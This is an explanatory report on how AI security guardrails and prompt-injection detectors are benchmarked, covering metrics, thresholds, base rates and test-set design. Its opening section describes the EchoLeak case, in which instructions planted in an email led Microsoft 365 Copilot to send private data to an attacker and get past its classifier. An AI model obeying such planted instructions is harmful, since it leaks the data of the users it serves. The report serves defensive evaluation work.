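# Benchmarks for AI security tools: comparison, industry practice, interoperability and compliance

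## What AI security tools do and why their scores are hard to compare

AI security tools protect AI systems from attack, find weaknesses in them, or use AI to do security work. Many of them guard applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, email assistants and "agents". Agents are programs in which a model carries out tasks by calling other software. A benchmark compares tools by running each one through the same trials and scoring the results. Many published scores come from the vendors themselves. The testing laboratory SecureIQLab (2026) says that security chiefs are buying tools based on these self-reported figures, with no independent baseline. The laboratory has an interest in saying so, but vendors' published scores do conflict, sometimes wildly.

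### Attacks on language models

An LLM receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single run of text, and it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this confusion with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the user types that text. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in something the model will read for someone else, such as a web page, an email, a shared document or data returned by a software tool (Microsoft, 2025). The user is then the victim, and the model acts with the user's permissions.

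A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid. Sources disagree on how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as one form of injection, while IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as different techniques. Ho's article for Microsoft, *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, uses "jailbreak" for any direct attack. This matters to buyers because a product that detects "jailbreaks" in Ho's sense may not scan documents.

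Data leakage is the disclosure of information that the application should have kept private, such as personal details, passwords or a company's internal files. It can result from an injection or from an ordinary mistake, such as when someone pastes confidential data into a prompt and the model later repeats it to somebody else.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined indirect injection with data leakage. Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's email. Researchers at the firm Aim Security found that an attacker could email the target instructions meant for Copilot, and that the target did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the target later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot found the email, followed its instructions and sent private information to the attacker's server. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive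 Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that the attack got past the classifier Microsoft used to catch such messages, as well as further restrictions on links and images.

According to Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had repaired it on its own servers by June. Willison, a software developer, sees the same pattern in a dozen earlier cases, in which a system has access to private data, takes in text from strangers, and can send data out.

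The official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, lists no exploitation by real attackers. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows two severity ratings for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, although both used the same scoring formula. Microsoft counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a limited ability to tamper with data, and the national database counted neither.

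### A list of risks and a catalogue of techniques

Two reference works supply much of the vocabulary that benchmarks use. One is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The current edition came out in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means that an AI system has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. The next seven are supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption (use so heavy that it runs up costs or knocks out the service), misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the developer's instructions, weaknesses in the vector databases from which an application retrieves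 documents, and careless handling of the model's output.

Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's list because of practitioners' judgement. It would not have made the list on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says security teams work hard to stop injections, so few clear cases become public. That is plausible, but public incident records cannot confirm it.

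MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it with help from industry. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists JPMorganChase, Lloyds and Standard Chartered among the contributors to a recent round of work, which added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. ATLAS now has monthly releases, and its contributors have begun to write code that imitates attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

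Neither work sets a pass mark. A vendor that says its product "covers the OWASP Top 10" may have tested it with five attacks for each risk or five thousand.

### Kinds of tool

A guardrail, also sold as an "AI firewall", inspects what enters or leaves a model and can block, change or flag it. Guardrail products report their findings in different forms. Amazon's check returns a severity score between 0 and 1 for each of three categories (jailbreak, prompt injection and prompt leakage), according to AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry*. Somebody therefore has to choose the score at which to act. Microsoft's Prompt Shields returns a yes or no, according to *Azure Prompt Shields*. Neither result stops anything by itself, and Microsoft notes that the application must then block the prompt or take some other defensive step. Akamai's guardrail offers a choice between monitoring, modifying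 and denying what it detects, according to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026).

Other tools leave the text alone and restrict what a model or agent can do with it. They withhold permissions, close known routes for data to leave, or require a person to approve an action. Microsoft calls the hard limits among these "deterministic" because a closed route stays closed whatever the model produces, while a classifier only makes an attack less likely to succeed. The company says it designs its systems assuming that some injections will succeed. OWASP (2026) has taken over an Agent Control Standard for enforcing such limits while an agent is running. These limits work only for routes that somebody thought to close, and the attackers' route in EchoLeak was still open.

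Scanners and red-teaming tools attack a system on its owner's behalf. NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak, for example, runs attacks against a model and reports which ones succeed. AppSec Santa's *Lakera Alternatives*, a product guide, counts more than 37 attack modules in garak. A good scanner finds real weaknesses, while a good guardrail stops attacks, so a benchmark for one is of little use for the other.

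Another group is security products that run on AI themselves. SecureIQLab's platform, SOCx, uses AI agents to generate, adapt and run attacks on other companies' security products. Because SOCx is an AI security tool that tests other AI security tools, anyone who relies on its results has to ask how accurate its agents are.

The label "AI security" does not always cover all of these tools. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) defines AI security as a layer that enforces rules while an AI system is running. The methodology excludes standalone firewalls for agents and products that review the state of a company's AI systems without intervening in them.

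### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has five parts: a system under test, a test set, a scorer, a metric and a reporting rule. One example is the Prompt Injection Test (PINT) from Lakera, which sells a guardrail called Lakera Guard. Lakera (2024) presents PINT as a neutral way to compare Lakera Guard with competing products.

The system under test is the exact product, version and configuration that the tester measures. For Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Lakera's results table lists the test date, 4 February 2025, but no settings. The test set is the collection of inputs. PINT's test set has 3,007 inputs, all in English: injections, jailbreaks, ordinary chats, public documents, and "hard negatives", which are harmless messages worded like attacks. Lakera keeps the set private so that nobody can train a product on it.

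The scorer is the procedure that marks each response right or wrong. In PINT, the product returns true or false, and the scorer compares that answer with a label. The metric turns those marks into a number, which in PINT is a percentage that Lakera calls the PINT score. The reporting rule determines which results appear and with what notes. For example, Lakera scored Meta's Prompt Guard only on jailbreak detection and treated its scores for indirect injection as out of scope. Lakera discloses this in a note well below the ranking, where a reader could easily miss it.

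Any of these parts can change while the product's name stays the same. In OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, the user supplies the guardrail's configuration and the labelled test set in separate files.

### Why two vendors' scores do not line up

GuardionAI, another guardrail vendor, has its own leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. Two products have results on both this leaderboard and PINT.

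| Product | PINT score, Lakera | Attacks caught, GuardionAI leaderboard | Harmless inputs flagged, GuardionAI leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 92.8% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 84.3% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 98.1% | no result | no result |
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | not listed | 84.6% | 16.3% |

The ranking of products also changes between tests. Amazon's product ranks above Microsoft's in Lakera's test but below it in GuardionAI's, which ranks products by F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Lakera tested the two products ten months apart, and either may have changed since.

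Some of the gap could come from differences in how much of each test set is harmless. If half the inputs are harmless, a tool that catches 5.7% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless inputs gives the right verdict 53% of the time. If nine-tenths are harmless, the same tool is right 90% of the time. Lakera says its own mix of hostile and harmless inputs resembles real traffic.

The attacks also differ between tests. PINT uses single inputs, while GuardionAI also used conversations that begin innocently and escalate over several turns, and an automated method that revises its attacks in response to the model's behavior. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that public test sets vary too: *deepset* contains direct injections, *BIPIA* indirect ones, and *NotInject* only harmless prompts with suspicious words in them. The choice of test set can greatly affect a product's score. *Prompt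 Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested the guardrail LLM Guard on a set in which harmless prompts contained attack-like language. LLM Guard caught 0.3% of the attacks when its threshold was set so that 5% of harmless prompts raised a false alarm.

Different thresholds also make scores hard to compare. GuardionAI set every product to medium or medium-high sensitivity, whereas the consultancy Wavestone left each product on its default settings in its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. No threshold is a natural standard. When *PIDS-Bench* (2026) trained one detector five times from different random starting points and picked the best threshold each time, those thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The paper left outside products at 0.5, so it ranks detectors only within each group. In *Gate AI*, a vendor's paper, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) list undisclosed thresholds among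 the main faults of published evaluations. To address this, they adjust their own detector until its false alarm rate matches a competitor's published rate. Where Lakera, a competitor, had published no rate for a test, they had to assume one.

Testers also disagree about what counts as catching an attack. Raucle's leaderboard credits alerts as well as blocks, so a guardrail in monitoring mode could get full marks while letting every attack reach the model.

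Vendors tend to rank first in their own tests. Lakera Guard leads Lakera's PINT benchmark, ModernGuard leads the table published by its maker, GuardionAI, and Alice, a third vendor, reports the highest F1 in a comparison of six detectors that included its own. This need not involve cheating, and Lakera says it never trains its product directly on PINT inputs. But part of the PINT test set comes from Lakera's private database of injections, and a company is likely to build its product around the attacks it knows best.

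*Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a documentation page for an open-source library of guardrails, states that two scores are comparable only if they share the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and test software. The library's code prevents scores that don't meet these conditions from appearing in the same column. By that standard, the PINT and GuardionAI figures for Bedrock Guardrails do not contradict each other, because they measure different things.

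### One purchase, four questions

Suppose a bank is choosing a guardrail for a customer-service assistant. Customers upload documents such as payslips and letters, and the assistant reads them and can look up accounts. It can therefore access private data and it reads text that the bank did not write, which are two of the three conditions in Willison's pattern. The third, a way for data to get out, depends on the design. A link in a reply might carry data to an attacker. If the attacker is the customer who uploaded the document, the reply itself is enough to leak other customers' data, unless the bank restricts every lookup to that customer's own accounts. No guardrail supplies that restriction, which has to be set in the assistant's permissions.

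The bank may first want to know which guardrail is better. It can only find out from a test that runs the guardrails under identical conditions and includes indirect injections in documents, since that is where the bank is exposed. A ranking based on jailbreaks typed into a chat window would be almost useless for this comparison.

The winning guardrail may not work well in the bank's own assistant. Letters about money often contain instructions to pay, transfer or disclose something, and a guardrail that flags them as attacks will block genuine customers. The bank can find out whether this happens only by running the guardrail inside the assistant, with documents like the ones its customers send.

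The guardrail must also work with the bank's other tools. Its alerts have to reach the security staff's monitoring system in a format that system can read. A graded score from Amazon also has to be handled differently from a yes or no from Microsoft. SecureIQLab scores this side of a product under "operational efficiency", separately from its ability to stop attacks.

Finally, the bank may have to satisfy a requirement from a regulator, an auditor or its own risk committee. First place on a leaderboard would help only a little. The bank would need to show which version of the tool the tester ran, with what settings, and that the same version protects its customers' accounts.

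## How detection tools are scored

A detector can flag an attack (a true positive, TP), miss an attack (a false negative, FN), pass a harmless request (a true negative, TN), or flag a harmless request (a false positive, FP). Nearly every published score for a guardrail is a ratio calculated from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of attacks that the tool catches |
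| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless requests that the tool flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and detection rate |

The detection rate depends only on the attacks in the test, and the false positive rate only on the harmless requests. Precision and F1 depend on both, so they can change when a tester adds more attacks or more harmless requests, even if the tool behaves the same way. F1 also leaves out true negatives, so the harmless requests a tool correctly lets through don't directly raise its score.

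### One detector, many scores

Most detectors give each input a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flag inputs whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests, so the detection rate and the false positive rate both rise. Precision usually falls, and F1 can rise or fall. Goehausen and Sousa report results for their own detector, Gate AI, at two thresholds on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets.

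| Gate AI's threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 95.4% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Looser | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

The looser setting wins on F1, although it flags four times as many harmless prompts.

Other detectors' detection rates fall far more when the threshold goes up. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on the output of simulated office, banking and travel tools from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. At its default threshold, the detector PIGuard caught about 74% of the injections and flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

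Some papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no buyer would tolerate. In *PIDS-Bench*, one detector had an AUC of 0.998 on the ordinary test set but still flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security topics. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Beyond AUROC*, that some detectors with a high AUC caught few attacks of a particular family when the false positive rate had to stay low.

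### When attacks are rare

On GuardionAI's leaderboard, ModernGuard catches the most attacks but also flags the most harmless prompts. If a company received 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 were attacks, and the leaderboard's rates held for this traffic, the four tested products would perform as follows.

| Product | F1 on the leaderboard | Attacks caught, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 999,000 | Precision | F1 on this traffic |
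|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI ModernGuard | 86.3% | 846 | 162,837 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 43.0% | 279 | 23,976 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 18.7% | 107 | 46,953 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 10.8% | 57 | 2,997 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The leaderboard lists ModernGuard's precision as 88.1%, but on traffic where 0.1% of requests are attacks, about 199 of every 200 of its alarms would be false. Both figures follow from the same detection rate and false positive rate. They differ because precision also depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are attacks. ModernGuard's published precision fits its published rates only if about 59% of the test prompts were attacks. The figures for the other three products imply between 55% and 59%.

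The base rate also changes the ranking. Bedrock Guardrails, last on the leaderboard, has the highest F1 on this traffic, although it misses 943 of the 1,000 attacks. When attacks are this rare, false alarms dominate F1, and a tool can score well by rarely raising one. When attacks make up most of a test set, F1 instead favors tools that flag too much. A tool that flagged every prompt would score over 70% on GuardionAI's mix and take second place. Goehausen and Sousa calculated that it would score 84.4% on theirs.

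A buyer can avoid the problem by comparing the counts directly. On this traffic, ModernGuard catches 567 more attacks than Azure Prompt Shields and raises 138,861 more false alarms, or about 245 for each extra attack caught. ModernGuard is the better choice only if a missed attack costs the company more than 245 times as much as a false alarm. For Gate AI, moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one would catch 35 more attacks and raise roughly 900 more false alarms for each of them. That could be worthwhile for an agent that can send money, but almost certainly not for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

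The rate of one attack in a thousand requests is an assumption, and a company should use its own estimate because precision depends heavily on the rate. In *PIDS-Bench*, the best detector trained for the paper had a precision of 89% when one request in ten was an attack, 43% at one in a hundred, and 7% at one in a thousand. The same detector had an F1 above 98% on the benchmark's ordinary test set, where slightly more than half the prompts were attacks.

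### Comparing tools at the same false positive rate

Every tool can reduce one kind of error by making more of the other, so a fair comparison holds one error rate fixed, usually the false positive rate. To fix it at 1%, for example, the tester runs each detector on the same harmless inputs, sets the threshold so that 1% of them are flagged, and counts how many attacks score above it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports detection at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because harmless prompts dominate real traffic and even a modest false positive rate may make a safeguard unusable.

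Liu compared fifteen detectors on AgentDojo at a false-positive rate of 1%. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on material resembling agents' tool output, caught 82.2% of injections, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, and PIGuard, which ranked thirteenth, caught 2.1%. Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs that he used for scoring, which slightly favours the detectors because a company has to choose its threshold in advance.

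Goehausen and Sousa fault published evaluations for not disclosing thresholds, or "operating points", and for tuning them separately for each dataset. A vendor that tests on ten datasets can choose the best threshold for each and publish ten flattering results, but a customer has to run one threshold on all traffic.

Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset can raise a tool's score. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* reports that Gate AI scored an F1 of 80.2% on the *BIPIA* test set with one threshold for all datasets, and 91.9% with a threshold chosen for that dataset alone. The *BIPIA* sample had only 125 prompts, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Across the whole collection, the paper reports that using a single threshold lowers F1 by a few points.

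Matching false positive rates is harder when the competitor is a closed product with a fixed setting, so Goehausen and Sousa adjust only Gate AI's threshold. On the *deepset* collection, where Lakera Guard's published false positive rate was 0.7%, Gate AI scored an F1 of 88.7% against Lakera's 82.3%. This method is fairer than comparing headline scores, but it has weaknesses, some of which they admit. They choose the matching threshold on the same prompts they use for scoring, which slightly inflates Gate AI's result. They also trained Gate AI on other parts of the same datasets, an advantage that Lakera Guard may not have had. For competitors other than Lakera, their main table shows a matched result only where matching improved Gate AI's score, and omits those where matching lowered it.

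Two vendors' figures for the same products show why the false positive rate has to appear beside the detection rate. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) gives Bedrock Guardrails a detection rate of 46.3%, eight times the 5.7% that GuardionAI reports for it. But the false positive rate is also higher, at 9.8% in Alice's test and 0.3% in GuardionAI's, so Bedrock may have been running at a more sensitive setting in Alice's test. Johnston doesn't give the setting. Azure's product scored about the same in both tests, catching 27.3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 2.8% in Alice's and 27.9% at 2.4% in GuardionAI's. The test prompts differed, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

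A detector's false positive rate may be higher on real users' prompts than in a test. Tehabsim and colleagues studied detectors that read a model's internal activity. They set each threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, would raise an alarm, then tested the detectors on harmless prompts that real people had typed into chatbots. With Llama-2, the false positive rate of a detector called MTK rose to 23.6% on one collection of real prompts and 20.0% on another. With three other models, it ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% on the first collection. Choosing a new threshold on real prompts lowered the false positive rate again, but the detectors then missed most attacks in some families. A bank that buys a guardrail "tuned to 5%" therefore needs to know which harmless prompts the vendor used to set the threshold.

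### Long documents

The bank's customers upload whole documents, but many detectors can read only a few hundred words at a time. A product may therefore cut a document into overlapping or adjoining windows, check each one, and flag the document if any window is flagged. If each window has a false positive rate p and the errors are independent, a document with N windows has a false positive rate of 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) works this out for a 2,000-word document that its detector cuts into 402 windows. A rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require a rate per window of about one in 40,000. Errors in neighbouring windows tend to occur together, so the document's real rate is probably lower than the formula gives, but it still rises with length.

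*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well defences work on long inputs. Its four tasks are reviewing academic papers, screening résumés, reviewing software changes and summarising email. The inputs run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Each task has 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones. In the main test of defences, the planted text posed as a message from someone in authority, such as a conference organiser, and told the model what verdict to give.

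Nine detectors classified documents by whether they contained an injection. On the synthetic papers, five of them gave the same answer every time. The last column below is based on the assumption that half the papers contain an attack.

| Detector | Harmless papers flagged | Attacks missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel, DistilBERT, known-answer detection | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| DeBERTa, embedding-vector detector | 0% | 100% | 0% |
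| Attention Tracker | 43% | 3% | 81% |
| PIShield | 0% | 34% | 80% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% | 0% | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% | 62% | 54% |

Three of the detectors flagged every paper and two flagged none, so all five are useless, even though the first three have a perfect detection rate and the other two have a perfect false positive rate. F1 is also misleading here, because it ranks the three that flagged everything above Prompt Guard, which at least distinguishes between some of the papers. The five detectors behaved exactly the same way on 100 real papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected.

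It is not clear how much of this failure comes from badly placed thresholds. The detector from *Defusing Explosive Prompts* kept an AUC of 0.998 on 2,000-word documents while its false positive rate at a fixed threshold climbed. It could still tell attacks from harmless text, so a higher threshold would have reduced its false positives. Liu and colleagues split their documents into segments of various sizes. Smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and no size gave any detector a good balance. Segment size is a different setting from the threshold, and only resetting the threshold would show whether the five detectors can separate the two kinds of paper at all.

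### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

Early tests of guardrails mostly used obviously harmless prompts. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts designed to provoke false alarms. It gave the field a standard way to measure over-blocking.

To build NotInject, Li and Liu ranked words by how often they occurred in known injections and in ordinary prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher in the injections. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed words unrelated to attacks. The model wrote harmless sentences around the remaining trigger words, and the researchers checked the results by hand. NotInject has three groups of 113 prompts, whose prompts contain one, two and three trigger words respectively. Detectors wrongly flagged requests such as a programmer's question about whether to "ignore" a warning message.

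The guardrails of 2024 did badly. Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 97% of attacks in Li and Liu's other tests but let through fewer than 1% of the harmless prompts in NotInject. ProtectAI's detector let through 57%, and Lakera Guard 88%. Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter, let through 99.7% but caught only 28% of attacks. Its high NotInject score shows the weakness of any test made up entirely of harmless prompts, which gives full marks to a tool that never raises an alarm.

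Newer guardrails do much better on the set. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its own guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the prompts. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, so it is still somewhat sensitive to individual words.

A detector that scores well on NotInject can still raise many false alarms. Li and Liu released a detector, InjecGuard, that they had trained to ignore trigger words, and it passed 87% of NotInject's samples. In Liu's later study, InjecGuard gave the same scores as PIGuard on every input. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs that AgentDojo's tools produce when there is no attack, including a confirmation that a password had been updated. In an agent, such a false alarm can end the user's task, a loss that utility tests measure directly.

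*PIDS-Bench* offers a likely explanation, based on retraining a detector with 419 extra harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. The false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on test prompts written in the same style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on security-related prompts from public collections. The detector had learned to recognise the researchers' style of harmless prompt. A different threshold could not solve the problem either, because about a third of the harmless prompts in the full stress set scored above 0.9, in the same range as real attacks. Across five training runs, no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 95% and a false positive rate of 10% or less on the prompts from public collections.

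### How far chance can move a score

A test uses a sample of the requests a tool might receive, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval's width depends mainly on the number of trials. With 100 documents per task, Liu and colleagues calculate that an interval can extend about 9.6 percentage points either side of the result, and they draw no conclusions from small differences between defences. Halving that margin takes roughly four times as many documents.

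Many comparisons between vendors are closer than this. Goehausen and Sousa calculate intervals by bootstrapping: they draw thousands of new samples at random from the test results and record how much the score varies. If a competitor's score falls inside Gate AI's interval, they call the result "within noise" and do not claim a win. Leaderboards rarely do this, although a one-point lead on a few hundred prompts is often too small to distinguish from chance.

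A detector's false positive rate also varies between training runs. The detector in *PIDS-Bench* that flagged 31.4% of harmless security prompts was trained five times, and 31.4% is the average. The interval for that average, based on 872 prompts, is 28.8% to 34.2%. The standard deviation across the five runs was 5.3 points, which is larger than the sampling error. A vendor that retrains its product could unintentionally change a customer's false alarm rate by several points.

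Some guardrails use a language model to judge inputs, and the model can give different verdicts on the same input. Running each input several times on an unchanged product shows how often that happens, but it doesn't enlarge the sample, so ten runs of the same 300 attacks still test only 300 attacks.

Perfect scores need the same caution. A guardrail that misses 1% of attacks of a certain kind still has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching 300 in a row. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

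The rule applies to false alarms too. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs in Liu's study, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%. It flagged 0.7% of 1,533 outputs from another benchmark. The 0.9% limit is a little too low, because the 339 outputs came from only 97 tasks and outputs from the same task tend to be similar. For the company with 1,000,000 requests, a false positive rate of 0.9% would mean about 9,000 false alarms.

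## Where the test attacks and harmless requests come from

Adding more prompts to a test narrows the confidence interval but doesn't make up for choosing the wrong prompts. Somebody has to decide which attacks to include, find or write them, label them, and choose the harmless requests. Any of these decisions can change a score by more than chance does.

### Building a test set

Benchmark builders usually start with a list of attack categories. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, sorts jailbreaks into manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn attacks, then picks datasets to represent them. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026), by Chen, Aranda and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses tactics instead, such as role play and obfuscation. A category list can reflect what was easy to collect. The HASTE list leaves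 out repeated tokens, a technique the team knew of, because the prompts they had collected contained no examples of it.

The attacks come from many sources. Chen and colleagues combine jailbreaks seen in real use, public benchmarks, their company's own findings and entries from hacking contests. Lakera takes some of PINT's injections from Gandalf, its online prompt injection game. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) is a dataset from a public contest. Contests attract inventive people, but players trying to win a game may not attack the way real attackers do.

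Altering existing prompts takes less work. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested their guardrail for Russian and English by disguising both harmful and harmless prompts with inserted symbols, changed capitals or the wrong keyboard layout. The guardrail flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless requests but 26.2% of those in the wrong keyboard layout. If they had disguised only the attacks, a guardrail that flagged all garbled text would have scored very well.

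Labels depend on somebody's policy about what counts as harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for material whose harmfulness depends on context. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results with these cases counted as safe and as unsafe. On the public dataset ToxicChat, the largest model's F1 is 82.8% when they count as safe and 68.9% when they count as unsafe. On Aegis, another dataset, F1 is higher when they count as unsafe, at 91.4% compared with 76.0%. The two datasets evidently differ in what they count as harmful. The report's headline average uses the better-scoring setting for each benchmark, which inflates the result just as choosing a separate threshold for each dataset would. Goehausen and Sousa also check for prompts that appear in several public datasets under conflicting labels, and send them for manual relabelling.

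Builders often write harmless examples to pair with the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard's training data pairs a request for instructions on making a bomb with one on making a cake, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. Oblakov and colleagues match prompts by subject, pairing drugs with pharmacology and fascism with the history of fascism. The prompts in their pairs are probably harder to tell apart, and closer to the ones where mistakes annoy real users.

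Software can easily find exact duplicates, but removing near-copies requires deciding how much overlap is too much. An early rule that Oblakov and colleagues tried would have removed 92–96% of their candidate training examples, and a later rule removed too many of the harmless partners. Goehausen and Sousa keep near-copies but run a second version of their test that puts each group of near-copies entirely in either the training data or the test data. A lower score in that version suggests that the detector had benefited from seeing near-copies of test prompts during training.

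### A fall from 91% to 34%

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. The public attacks included blunt requests for harmful material and jailbreaks collected from the internet. Most of the new ones presented a request as part of plausible work, such as academic research or a company's security review.

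Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the public test prompts, which is known as contamination. Young argues that buyers should therefore judge guardrails mainly by how well they handle unfamiliar attacks.

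The published gaps can also reflect differences in the share of harmless prompts, not just contamination. They compare accuracy, which counts a harmless prompt as correct when the guardrail lets it through. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guardrail that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, a gap of 31 points without any contamination.

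The paper's totals allow the attacks to be separated out. The paper does not report results on the ten new harmless prompts separately, so the ranges below cover every possible result on them.

| Guardrail | Published gap, in points | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
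| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's gap remains, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's nearly disappears because it caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalises well in the sense that it caught about half of both the old and the new attacks, but its small gap means little because the guardrail is so inaccurate. It also misclassified a third of the harmless prompts, and in 11.1% of its responses it answered the request instead of classifying it.

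### Leaked prompts or harder ones

The new prompts were harder. Across all the models, the error rate on attacks framed as corporate business was 96.8%, and the best model caught only a quarter of them. Contamination could explain high scores on the public prompts, but not why nearly every guardrail missed these attacks.

Some of the new prompts labelled as attacks may not be attacks. The paper's examples of "boundary cases" include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and one from a student revising for a toxicology exam. The error rates imply that nearly all of the ten boundary cases were scored as prompts a guardrail should refuse. Another category includes a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family. A guardrail built to catch dangerous content could reasonably let all of these through. Young reports near-perfect agreement between the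 people who labelled the new prompts, but that shows only that they applied the same policy.

A third possibility is that guardrails learn the style of particular datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, trained detectors on 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. The detectors read the internal activity of a language model, and one of them had an AUC of 0.997 on unseen prompts from the same datasets. When Fomin instead left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on the omitted one, the pooled AUC fell to 0.912. The detector had not seen the prompts in either test, so memorised test items can't explain the difference.

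A separate classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising a prompt as coming from one of them was enough to label it correctly. But the fall also occurred on mixed datasets, and removing the shortcuts Fomin had found barely changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the gap.

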